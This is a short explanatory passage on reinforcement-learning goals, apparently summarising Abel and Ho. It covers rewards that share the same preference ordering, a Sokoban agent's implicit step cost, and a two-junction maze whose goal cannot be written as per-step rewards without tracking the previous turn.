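Abel and Ho also distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form is a set of rewards and the meaning is the ranking of behaviours they produce. Different rewards can have the same meaning. For example, adding the same amount to all of Brown and Young's scores would not change which object an agent prefers. The distinction also makes the Sokoban network's missing step cost less worrying. If a network still takes the shorter route in nearly every level without an internal step cost, its goal has a different form from the training reward but almost the same meaning.

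Abel and Ho explain that some goals can't be expressed as rewards for single steps. In a maze with two junctions, where both turns at the first lead to the second, the goal might be to turn the same way at both. If each turn at each junction has its own reward, left-left and right-right together earn exactly as much as left-right and right-left together, because both pairs use the same four turns. The two correct routes therefore can't both earn more than the two wrong ones. This is the exclusive-or problem again, and the solution is to let the reward depend on the previous turn. A robot that alternates between the arms of a T-maze has a goal of this kind, so an experimenter who considered only places to reach as candidate goals would not find it.
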